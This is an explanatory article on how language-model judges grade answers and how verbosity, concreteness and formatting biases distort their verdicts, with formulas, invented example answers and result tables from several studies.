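# Verbosity and concreteness biases in language models that grade answers to questions

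## How does a language model grade an answer?

Language models are programs that produce text in reply to a prompt. To test how well one answers questions, researchers usually give it a few hundred or a few thousand questions and mark the answers. People can do the marking, but this is slow and costs money. Since about 2023, a second language model has done much of it instead. Researchers call this second model a judge and the text it grades the candidate answer. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly as using a language model to evaluate things by preset rules, criteria or preferences. The output may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence.

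A language model that grades answers, called a judge, can make mistakes for reasons that have little to do with whether an answer is right. Verbosity bias is the tendency to favour a longer answer even when the extra length does not improve it. Concreteness bias is the tendency to give an answer more credit for specific-looking material, such as figures, citations, technical terms or tables, whether or not that material is correct. Knowing what a judge receives, what it returns and how people check its work helps explain how either bias could change a grade.

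### Factoid questions and open questions

A factoid question has a short, checkable answer, such as a name or a date. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test made up of 4,326 such questions. One is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the answer is Michio Sugeno. Each question must be worded so that only one answer is right. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" is too vague, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so the question has to specify the city or the company. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if two people, working separately, arrived at the same answer. That answer is the reference answer, also called the gold answer.

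An open question calls for an explanation or a discussion and has many acceptable answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 questions with follow-ups, most of them open. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and another asks how GDP, inflation and unemployment relate to each other, and two excellent answers to either might have no sentences in common.

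The border between the two kinds is blurry. A request for an example of a government monopoly in the United States has a short answer, but several answers are correct. Short questions can also get long replies. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, notes that current models often write more than the question needs. Its example is a question about who governed Assam in early 1949. The reference answer is two words long, but the model's reply is three sentences long and includes unrequested dates of office. Length can therefore affect the grading even when the right answer is a single name.

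### Three ways to use a judge

Zheng and colleagues distinguished three formats that are still standard. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two candidate answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one candidate answer and returns a score, typically from 1 to 10. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a reference answer, and the judge checks the candidate against it. These formats can be combined, for example by including a reference answer in a pairwise comparison.

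In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs per question and a hundred make 4,950. The order of the two answers can also affect the verdict, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Scoring each answer separately requires fewer judgments when there are many models, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may change when someone replaces the judge model. Most open questions have no reference answer to check against.

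The formats also differ in what they ask for. The default pairwise and scoring prompts of Zheng and colleagues list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, all of which end up in one verdict. An answer can gain on depth and detail while it loses on accuracy. A reference-guided prompt for factoid questions is much narrower. The one below rewords a prompt from *Cortex* (2026), a paper that uses SimpleQA as one of its tests, and fills it in with the award question and an invented candidate answer:

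```
Check the candidate answer against the reference answer.

A  correct: agrees with the reference and contradicts nothing in it
B  incorrect: wrong, partial, or with a false statement added
C  not attempted: a refusal, or too vague to check

Question: Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?
Reference answer: Michio Sugeno
Candidate answer: That year the award went to Michio Sugeno.

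Reply with one letter.
```

The correct output is the single letter A. It would be B if the candidate answer named another person, and C if the answer were "I don't know". A program then counts the letters, and the share of A's is the tested model's score. Pairwise prompts usually ask for a short explanation before the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compare two answers about how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life, its explanation described one as repetitive and the other as "more helpful, relevant, and detailed".

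Even this narrow task requires some judgement, so the original SimpleQA prompt is well over a page long. Under its rules, a wrong name hedged with "I think" is still wrong. If the reference answer is 120k, an answer of 124k counts as correct and 113k counts as incorrect.

### Why judges replaced string matching

Before language models were used as judges, short programs graded answers by comparing strings of characters. In the strictest test, exact match, the program converts the candidate answer and a reference answer to lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and gives credit only if the two are then identical. A milder test, the F1 score, gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the candidate's words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate.

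*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Ho, Boudin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which exact match and F1 both reject a reply that any person would accept. The reference answer is "EPA" and the candidate is "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)". Exact match gives a score of 0. For F1, one of the candidate's four words matches the reference, so precision is 0.25 and recall is 1. The F1 score is therefore 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4, below the 0.5 that the paper counts as a pass.

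String matching was tolerable while question-answering systems copied a few words out of a passage, but it became unreliable once models began to reply in sentences. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) collected twelve systems' answers to 301 factoid questions and had people grade every answer. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human grading.

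In a second run, the same model's prompt included 64 sample questions with answers, which showed it the expected form. Exact match rose to 33.9%, nearly three times the earlier figure, while the human score rose by only about four points, to 75.8%. Most of the increase in exact match therefore came from the change in format, which helps explain the earlier gap. Exact match also gave the wrong ranking, placing this version of InstructGPT second from last of the twelve systems when the human graders had placed it first.

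Kamalloo and colleagues then examined 493 answers that people had accepted but exact match had rejected. About half gave the reference answer in different words, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the reference was "1995". Another fifth were valid answers missing from the reference list, to questions with several valid answers. In 15%, the answer differed from the reference in how specific it was, for instance giving a year instead of a full date. Some of the references were wrong.

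A looser string test, which accepts any reply containing the reference answer, would fix some of these cases, including the Michael Jordan one. But it would also accept a reply that mentions the right name only to reject it, and it would still fail when a correct reply is worded differently. One of the 301 questions asked for a former name of Beijing. The reference answer was "Peking", and a model answered "Jicheng", which is also correct. Comparing characters can't establish that, but a language model may have learned the fact in training. Kamalloo and colleagues tried a language model as a judge, with a four-line prompt. Its scores were much closer to the human ones than the exact match scores were, though it made mistakes of its own.

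Later, stronger judges widened the advantage over string matching. Ho and colleagues compared three graders with human marks on 1,288 answers, using a correlation on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. Exact match reached 0.22, F1 reached 0.40, and a judge built on the open model Qwen 2.5 72B reached 0.85. String tests don't work for open questions without a reference answer, because they have nothing to match.

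### How people measure a judge's errors

Researchers test a judge by having people mark a sample of the same answers and treating the human marks as the truth. A judge that marks answers only as correct or incorrect can err by marking a wrong answer correct (a false acceptance) or a correct answer incorrect (a false rejection).

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, reports how often each of the four possible outcomes occurred for one judge. The judge and humans both said "correct" for 61.2% of the answers and both said "incorrect" for 27.1%. Another 0.9% were false acceptances, which the judge called correct and humans called incorrect, and 10.8% were false rejections, the reverse. The judge and humans therefore agreed on 88.3% of the answers. This figure, called percent agreement, is the most common measure of a judge's quality and the easiest to misread.

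Suppose humans mark 90 of 100 answers correct, and a judge marks all 100 correct. Percent agreement is 90%, slightly better than for the judge in the statute study, even though this judge accepted all ten wrong answers and would have done so without reading them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same extreme case, in which a judge that accepts everything gives a score of 100% whatever the true accuracy is.

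Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much better the agreement is than chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept its own overall rate of "correct" marks but assigned them at random. In the example, the judge marks 100% of answers correct and the humans mark 90% correct. By chance, both would mark an answer correct in 1.00 × 0.90 = 90% of cases and incorrect in 0 × 0.10 = 0%, so pₑ = 0.90. The observed agreement is also 0.90, so κ = (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

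Real graders with similar percent agreement can also have very different kappas. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), a test of how well models adapt to context, two recent judges agreed on 90.8% of verdicts, but their kappa was only 0.453. *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, reports percent agreement and kappa between a judge and a human reviewer, and between two human reviewers. For the statute study, kappa can be calculated from the four percentages above.

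| Graders compared | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Invented judge that accepts everything, and humans | 90.0% | 0 |
| Two judges in *ContextAdapt* | 90.8% | 0.45 |
| Judge and a human reviewer in *BLUEX v2* | 89.5% | 0.69 |
| Judge and humans in *Beyond Case Law* | 88.3% | 0.74 |
| Two human reviewers in *BLUEX v2* | 94.5% | 0.82 |

The last row shows that people do not agree perfectly either, so 0.82 is a more realistic ceiling for that task than 1. Even strong judges show a gap between percent agreement and kappa on open questions. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on the questions of Zheng and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and its agreement with human preferences was 84.9%. Part of that gap arises because the agreement figure leaves out the cases that humans called a tie.

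*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) replaced kappa in a later version with a閉closely related measure, Scott's pi, because kappa has known theoretical problems. A more serious limitation for this report is that neither measure distinguishes false acceptances from false rejections, so a judge that is too lenient and a judge that is too strict can have the same kappa. Any report of kappa therefore also needs the counts of both kinds of error.

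### Random error and bias

The direction of a judge's errors matters because false acceptances raise a model's score above its true value and false rejections lower it. In the statute study, humans marked 72.0% of answers correct. The judge falsely accepted 0.9% of all answers and falsely rejected 10.8%, so the score it gave was 72.0 + 0.9 − 10.8 = 62.1%.

If a judge accepts wrong answers as often as it rejects right ones, its errors largely cancel, and they cancel better as the number of answers grows. For example, if such a judge errs on one answer in ten, its errors will typically leave the score about three percentage points off on 100 answers and about 0.3 points off on 10,000. This is random error, and some of it shows up when the judge grades the same answer more than once and gives different grades.

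Bias pushes grades in one direction, so a larger test does not remove it. If every error of that judge were a false acceptance, the score would be ten points too high whether the test had 100 answers or 10,000, and the larger test would only make the wrong score look more precise. Repeating the test does not help either. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always favoured the first answer would give the same verdicts on every run.

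Some one-sided errors do limited harm. Thakur and colleagues compare a consistently harsh judge to a strict teacher, who marks too low but may still rank the class correctly. In their test on trivia questions, a small judge, Mistral 7B, agreed with humans only moderately on single answers but ranked nine models almost exactly as the humans did. One-sided errors can still shrink the differences between models' scores. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Such a judge would give a model with a true accuracy of 50% a score of 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% a score of 84%, reducing a gap of 40 points to 24.

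A bias towards some feature of the answer, such as verbosity or concreteness, is worse, because models differ in how much of that feature they produce. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right, but the first answers in one line and the second in three paragraphs full of numbers. If the judge accepts every right answer, and also ten of the second model's wrong answers but none of the first's, the first model scores 70 and the second scores 80.

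## When is a preference for long or specific answers a bias?

The bias is easy to see in the two models just described, because the second model's ten extra points all came from wrong answers. It is harder to see when both answers are acceptable. The longer one may explain more, the more specific one may be more useful, and a judge may be right to prefer it. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) argue in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that, unlike gender and race, which should have no influence on a decision, the wordiness of an answer should count when someone grades it. A definition of bias therefore has to allow for legitimate preferences.

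### Quality and irrelevant features

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, do this by separating an answer's quality from its other features. For two answers, an ideal judge's verdict s depends only on quality:

s = f(Q₁, Q₂)

Here Q₁ and Q₂ stand for how well each answer does what the question asks. A real judge's verdict may also depend on irrelevant features of the answers, Z₁ and Z₂, and on the context C, such as a remark that most people prefer one of them:

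s = f(Q₁, Q₂, Z₁, Z₂, C)

The judge is biased if changes in Z or C systematically change its verdicts while Q₁ and Q₂ stay the same.

A judge can also be wrong about quality itself. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, an answer gives the square root of 36 as 7, on the false grounds that 7 times 7 is 36. A judge that accepts this may just be bad at arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues call this a judgment error and distinguish it from bias. A judge that knows more should make fewer such errors, but it could still favour long answers.

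The formulas don't specify which features count as quality, and length is a difficult case because answers that cover more of the question are usually longer. A grader shows verbosity bias when it gives credit for a sentence that only repeats the previous one. If it gives credit for a sentence that supplies a missing reason, it is rewarding completeness, because that sentence improves the answer.

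The name "concreteness bias" comes from *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), which counts citations, numbers and complex terminology as specific details. Zhou and colleagues put citations under authority bias instead, as does *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The broader definition, which includes citations, suits grading answers to questions because figures, technical terms and sources often appear together in them. Under that definition, the two biases overlap when the authority is a citation, but a quotation from a famous person could produce authority bias without containing any specific detail.

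Formatting bias is a judge's preference for headings, lists or bold type when the content is the same. A preference for tables can be a formatting bias or a concreteness bias, since a table is a layout but may also add figures that the plain version lacked.

### Four answers to one question

The award question from the previous section, whose reference answer is Michio Sugeno, shows how these definitions work. The four candidate answers below are made up, as are Alan Whitcombe and the publication cited.

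```
Short and right
  Michio Sugeno.

Padded and right
  The recipient of the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 was
  Michio Sugeno. In 2010, in other words, Michio Sugeno was the
  person who received this award.

Detailed and wrong
  Alan Whitcombe received it for his 1987 work on stochastic
  threshold networks, which cut classification error by 38%
  (Proceedings of the Neural Systems Society, vol. 12, p. 143).

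Tabulated and wrong
  Year | Award                       | Recipient
  2010 | IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award | Alan Whitcombe
```

The question asks for one name and both answers give it, so the padded answer adds nothing useful. If a judge regularly gives such padded answers 9 out of 10 and the short ones 7, it has a verbosity bias. Had the question also asked what the award was for, a longer answer with the correct reason would deserve the higher score. In correct-or-incorrect grading, both answers should pass, so padding cannot earn a correct answer extra credit.

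A judge that marks the detailed answer correct has made a false acceptance, but this alone does not establish concreteness bias. The judge may have misread the reference answer, or it may accept any name. A researcher can check by having it also grade the bare answer "Alan Whitcombe". If it rejects the bare name but accepts the detailed answer, the added text changed the verdict. The cause could still be length, so the researcher also needs to test an answer that repeats the wrong name until it is as long as the detailed one. Deleting only the citation from the detailed answer then shows how much the citation contributed.

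The padded right answer has 27 words and the detailed wrong one has 28, so a judge that prefers the wrong one in a pairwise comparison is not doing so because of its length.

The table should be compared with a sentence that has the same content: "In 2010 the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award went to Alan Whitcombe." A judge that rejects the sentence but accepts the table has a formatting bias, because it is responding to the layout. If the table also had a column of invented prize sums, concreteness bias could be involved too. In every case, the pattern has to recur over many questions to count as bias, since a single changed verdict may be random.

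### Desirability and information mass

On open questions the control versions are harder to write, because extra text usually adds some information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from what it carries. They start from the win rate, the share of instructions on which a judge prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model:

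WinRate(m, b) = 𝔼ₓ[ 1{ Qₑ(zₘ|x) > Qₑ(z_b|x) } ]

Here x is an instruction, zₘ and z_b are the answers of the tested model and the baseline, and Qₑ is quality as judge e sees it. The expression in braces counts as 1 when the tested model's answer has the higher quality and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼ₓ averages over the instructions. Hu and colleagues then assume that quality has two parts:

Qₑ(z|x) ∝ Dₑ(z|x) + Hₑ(z|x)

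D is desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which generally grows with length. The measure of H is conditional entropy, which is lower for repetitive text than for varied text.

The experiments used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, with a GPT-4 model from November 2023 as both baseline and judge. Ordinary answers from this model have a win rate of 50% by construction. One experiment varied desirability while keeping entropy as steady as possible. Answers written to be illogical, contradictory, toxic or full of unrelated detail fell well below 50%, and answers written to be logical or relevant rose above it. The most informative condition repeated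 the same answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information. The win rate fell below 50%, so the judge was not rewarding length as such.

In another experiment, they changed the amount of information by asking for concise or detailed answers. The win rates were 16.0% for concise answers and 65.8% for detailed ones. They also had GPT-4 write answers within five ranges of length, and compared these with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

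| Words requested | Average words | Average entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The win rate falls in the last row although entropy is still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute this to lower desirability, for instance because very long answers become less consistent. That is plausible, but they did not measure desirability separately to confirm it. Their formula can likewise explain a win rate only after the fact, because it adds a probability to an entropy with no set weight for either.

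The larger gap for the question of bias is that both terms describe what the judge responds to, and entropy does not distinguish true information from false. The detailed answer about Alan Whitcombe has plenty of information mass, but all of that information is invented. The experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 favoured long answers largely for the material in them, but they do not establish that the material deserved credit.

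#### Comparing answers of similar length

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, which uses the five sets of answers in the table as baselines. It compares a 150-word candidate answer with a baseline answer of at most 200 words, and a 700-word candidate with a baseline answer of 600 to 800 words, so neither candidate can win by being several hundred words longer than its baseline.

They checked this against the preferences of 25 technology industry workers with expertise in language models. On three sets of GPT-4 answers, the judge's ordinary win rates differed from the human ones by 3.5 to 5.2 points. Matching lengths reduced the differences to about one point.

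Before the lengths were matched, however, GPT-4 surprisingly chose the concise answers more often than people did. Their win rate was 16.0% with GPT-4 as the judge and only 10.8% with people. Matching the lengths also raised the human figure, to 29.6%. People evidently liked the longer answers too, and length matching removes that shared preference whether or not it was justified. A length-matched comparison shows which answer is better at a given length, but it doesn't credit a model for writing a long reply when the question needs one.

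Length matching also helps little with factoid questions. All four answers about the award would fall into the shortest range, where a one-word answer can still be compared with a 200-word answer. Hu and colleagues warn that rewriting a baseline answer to a set length may change its quality.

### What each test design can show

The simplest test is to check whether a grader prefers longer answers among those that models naturally write. Saito and colleagues had a small model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, and had GPT-4 compare pairs of them in both orders. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. They point out that this doesn't demonstrate a bias, because the longer answers may have been better. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge recorded speech, reduces this problem by looking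 only at pairs with equal ratings. A preference for the longer answer in these pairs is stronger evidence of bias, though answers with equal ratings can still differ slightly in quality.

#### Padding an answer

Researchers can instead lengthen an answer without adding information, but how they instruct a model to do this matters. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) prompts a model to add relevant but redundant sentences and no new information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) prompts a model to write a solution two to three times as long, with more explanation and every step in detail. Some readers would find that version easier to follow, so a preference for it over the original would not be clear evidence of bias. The study avoids this problem by testing whether the judge can pick a correct answer over an incorrect one.

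A model asked to rewrite an answer may also make changes nobody requested, such as correcting spelling mistakes. *RATE* (2024) therefore has the model rewrite a text twice, first to change a feature and then to change it back. It demonstrates the method on reward models, which give texts a numerical score and are mostly used to train other models. One example tested whether starting a text with a vowel affects its score. The original text started with a vowel, contained typos and scored −7.6. The first rewrite started with a consonant and the second with a vowel, and both scored −5.6. The two-point gain came from correcting the typos, but comparing the original with the first rewrite would attribute it to the opening letter. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the letter had no effect. Judging by this method's results, much of the apparent length bias in reward models may be an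 artefact of cruder tests.

#### Expansion beside truncation

Padding tests alone do not show whether a judge ignores padding or ignores content altogether. Soumik (2026) therefore uses two kinds of pair. In 50 expansion pairs, a model added filler to a short answer, lengthening it from 64 words to 178 on average. In 25 truncation pairs, a program cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete.

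For the expansion pairs, Soumik subtracts the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. If a judge prefers the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs and the shorter in 10, and calls the rest ties, its score is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. The two kinds of pair together distinguish three types of judge:

| Type of judge | Expansion score | Complete answer chosen in truncation pairs |
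|---|---|---|
| Favours length | Positive | Nearly always |
| Responds to quality | Zero or negative | Nearly always |
| Ignores both | Zero | About half the time |

Soumik's five judges scored between −0.12 and +0.44, and all of them nearly always chose the complete answer. However, in 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be an expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, but they don't compare an answer with a padded copy of itself, as intended.

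To test for formatting bias, the same dataset includes 50 answers, each written both in plain prose and with markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. Soumik also asked two people which version they would rather read, because a layout that helps readers would be a real advantage.

#### Changing one answer and counting changed verdicts

Ye and colleagues automated this kind of test in a framework they call CALM. For verbosity, they took 500 questions in mathematics and science, each with a better and a worse answer. The judge chose between the two. GPT-4-Turbo then lengthened the worse answer while keeping its essential content, and the judge chose again. For authority bias, the added material was a fake book reference, web address or quotation. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same:

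RR = (1/N) × Σ 1{ yᵢ = ŷᵢ }

N is the number of pairs, yᵢ is the verdict on pair i before the change, and ŷᵢ is the verdict after it. Since judges sometimes contradict themselves anyway, Ye and colleagues also compute a consistency rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same when nothing has changed. This rate is needed to interpret the first figure. GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts when fake citations were added, but on similar questions it kept only 85.6% with no change at all, so the 84.6% alone would overstate the bias.

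The robustness rate does not record which way a verdict moved, so a judge that dislikes long answers can have the same rate as one that likes them. Nor does it take account of which answer is right. A judge that picks the wrong answer both times counts as robust, an objection that Zhou and colleagues raise. Their alternative, the bias sensitivity rate, considers only the verdicts that were correct at first:

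BSR = (verdicts correct before and wrong after the change) / (verdicts correct before the change)

If a judge gets 80 pairs right and then gets 8 of them wrong, its rate is 10%. This rate is closer to what a user of the judge wants to know, but it includes some random changes. Across Zhou and colleagues' tests of twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from correct to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to correct on 291, so part of its 10.2% rate is probably instability rather than bias.

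Their test of concreteness bias removes details from the better answer and adds details to the worse one. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checks that the better answer is still better, and the researchers drop any pair that fails this check. This guards against faulty rewrites, but it may also discard the pairs that a judge is most likely to get wrong.

#### Pairs written by hand

Park and colleagues examined the mistakes of several judges, guessed which features had caused them, and tested each guess on further examples. They then built a set of 80 pairs of answers covering six biases, partly edited or written by hand. All the authors had to agree that one answer was objectively right and that the wrong one had the feature the bias favors. One of their own judges became markedly less accurate when the wrong answer was more than twice as long as the right one, so they kept the lengths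 within that limit for every bias except length bias. Zhou and colleagues adopted the same limit.

Such pairs can show that a judge will choose a wrong answer full of detail over a right one of similar length. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary grading, because Park and colleagues started from cases that judges had got wrong. Without a plain version of each wrong answer for comparison, a failure on one pair could also be an error that the detail didn't cause.

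### Accuracy when the longer answer is right, and when it is wrong

One measure works with natural answers and still allows for the fact that longer answers are often better. It needs pairs in which the better answer is known, and it splits them by whether that answer is the longer or the shorter one. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, define it as:

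length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs. A judge that always picks the better answer will choose the longer one 70 times, but its accuracy is 100% both when the longer answer is better and when the shorter one is, so the difference is zero. Another judge gets 63 of the first 70 pairs right (90%) but only 18 of the other 30 (60%), a difference of 30 points. Its overall accuracy is 81%, which doesn't show this difference. The same judge would score 69% if the shorter answer were better in 70 of the pairs.

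A negative result means that the judge favours short answers. *One Bias After Another* reports both positive and negative results for reward models. One model, built on the older language model DeBERTa, picked the correct maths answer 83.7% of the time when it was the verbose one and 49.5% when it was the concise one, a difference of +34.2 points. Another, AllenAI-Llama-8B, picked the correct answer 56.2% of the time when it was the verbose one and 81.2% when it was the concise one, a difference of −25.0 points.

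Saito and colleagues had earlier subtracted error rates instead of accuracies, which gives the same number. The measure also works for features other than length. Zou and colleagues, who study judges of answers about images, split their pairs by which answer was more informative, meaning it went further beyond a minimal reply. For GPT-4o the difference was 59.0 points on one test and still 44.6 after they equalised the lengths, so most of this preference was not for length.

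The result depends on the accuracy of the labels for which answer is better. Saito and colleagues used human preferences, and the people in their data also tended to favour longer answers. Their figure therefore measures how far a judge departs from people, who may share some of its bias. The two groups of pairs may also differ in difficulty. If the shorter answer tends to win only narrowly, even an unbiased judge will make more mistakes on those pairs.

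The measure also ignores how much longer one answer is. Saito and colleagues note that a judge could do well on pairs with a large gap in length and badly on pairs with a small one, or the reverse, and still score close to zero. They recommend accompanying the score with a plot of the judge's accuracy against the difference in length.

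## How much does length change a judge's verdict?

In 2023, the effect of length varied greatly between models. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding anything new, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so that the longer answer made every point in the list twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so in two (8.7%). All three judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so the repetition must have affected their verdicts.

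With only 23 answers, the rates are rough. GPT-4's two failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The test also covers only lists, and wordy answers in ordinary use rarely repeat themselves so completely.

### Longer answers that nobody padded

In the first experiment by Saito and colleagues, GPT-4 strongly preferred longer answers, though those answers may have been better. The preference depended on the prompt. It grew smoothly with the difference in length for a travel blog and an email to a professor, but for a blog post comparing smartphones, GPT-4's verdicts varied widely when the difference was small.

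The next test used pairs of conversations in which a person had already picked the more helpful assistant. GPT-4 agreed with the person 32.8 percentage points more often when the person had picked the longer conversation, and GPT-3.5 did so 42.8 points more often. Both models therefore favored length more than people did.

The two models are much closer here than in the repeated-list test. GPT-4 apparently detected plain repetition but still favoured longer answers when the extra text added information. Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest the same. The effect of length also depends on the task. Saito and colleagues cite an earlier study of summaries in which GPT-4 preferred the short ones on faithfulness and coverage, mainly when it scored them one at a time.

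### Padding the worse of two answers

Ye and colleagues used 500 pairs of answers for CALM's verbosity test. Both answers in each pair reach the correct result, but the worse one is less clear and less coherent. The table shows how often six judges kept their verdicts after the worse answer was padded, how often they kept them when nothing had changed, and the difference.

| Judge | Same verdict after padding | Same verdict on a repeat | Difference in points |
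|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 99.8% | 2.1 |
| Claude-3.5 | 95.2% | 99.9% | 4.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 99.0% | 7.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.7% | 97.0% | 8.3 |
| ChatGPT | 90.0% | 99.8% | 9.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 88.4% | 99.4% | 11.0 |

Padding therefore changed roughly 2 to 11 verdicts in 100 beyond those that change by chance. As the padding grew, some judges became less likely to choose the longer answer, while others became more likely to choose it.

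The effect would probably be larger when the two answers are closer in quality. Ye and colleagues found that biases in general had a larger effect on their other main dataset, where the answers tend to be closer, and suggest that a clear difference in quality makes a verdict less susceptible to bias.

### The same test on judges from 2026

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) reran CALM's tests on seven language-model judges. CALM had also tested two of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo (which CALM calls ChatGPT) and GPT-4o. The other five were models from 2026. The prompt told every judge to ignore the length of the answers.

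Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers. CALM's released data always lists the better answer first, so a judge biased towards the first answer could pick the better one regardless of padding. They also added a test in which the better answer is padded. If only the worse answer is padded, a judge biased against padding will look perfectly robust, because its bias pushes it towards the right verdict.

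The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer:

| Judge | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

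GPT-3.5 Turbo favors padded answers, so its accuracy falls when the worse answer is padded and rises when the better one is. The five newer judges favor the unpadded answer. Padding the worse answer changed at most 3 in 100 of their verdicts beyond chance, and their accuracy rose slightly. Padding the better answer changed between 10 and 19 in 100. Under CALM's original design, all five would have counted as robust to length.

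The shuffling may also explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than in the original study, with 16 changed verdicts in 100 beyond chance instead of about 10. In the rerun, it strongly favoured whichever answer came first. If the better answer always came first in CALM's own runs, that preference would have made the model less likely to switch to the padded one. The sampling settings also differed, so this is only a likely explanation.

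#### Is it wrong to penalise padding?

One question is about the price of a pen that costs $1 less than a magazine. The better answer works out the price in three plain sentences. The worse answer gets the same result in slang and ends with "the pen's a dollar, dude". The padded version of the better answer adds phrases such as "interestingly enough" and states several steps twice.

Ye and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write the pairs, and their prompt listed concise language among the marks of a better answer. Padding the better answer removes some of its advantage, so a judge that switches to the other answer may sometimes be right. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that such rewrites can change more than the intended feature, and they did not have people check afterwards which answer was better. Some of GPT-6.1 Sol's drop from 94% to 75% could therefore be sound judgement. But the judge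 was told to ignore length, and a user relying on that instruction would not expect a fifth of the verdicts to change.

Both answers in each pair are correct, so the test measures how padding affects a judge's choice between them, not how often a judge would accept a wrong answer because it is long.

### Judges that return only probabilities

Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on eight typed decision models. Such a model receives a text and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. Most are language models retrained for this purpose. They cost far less to run than an ordinary judge, which makes them attractive for grading in bulk.

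Padding the worse answer had almost no effect on six of the eight models, changing at most one verdict in 100 beyond chance. Solar Decide changed 6 verdicts in 100 and Clef Flash changed 10. Clef Flash chose the padded answer more often whether it was the better or the worse one, so it has an ordinary verbosity bias. Padding the better answer changed between 2 and 14 verdicts in 100 across the eight models. The effects were largest in D1 (14), Jev (9) and Kev (9), which all moved away from the padded answer.

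Two of the models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also tested as an ordinary judge. When the better answer was padded, Qwen3.8-27B changed 10% of its verdicts, Clef 6% and Perplexity Decider 2%. Judges built on the same base model can evidently respond differently to length. The study cannot separate the effect of retraining from the effects of the different request format and the missing explanation.

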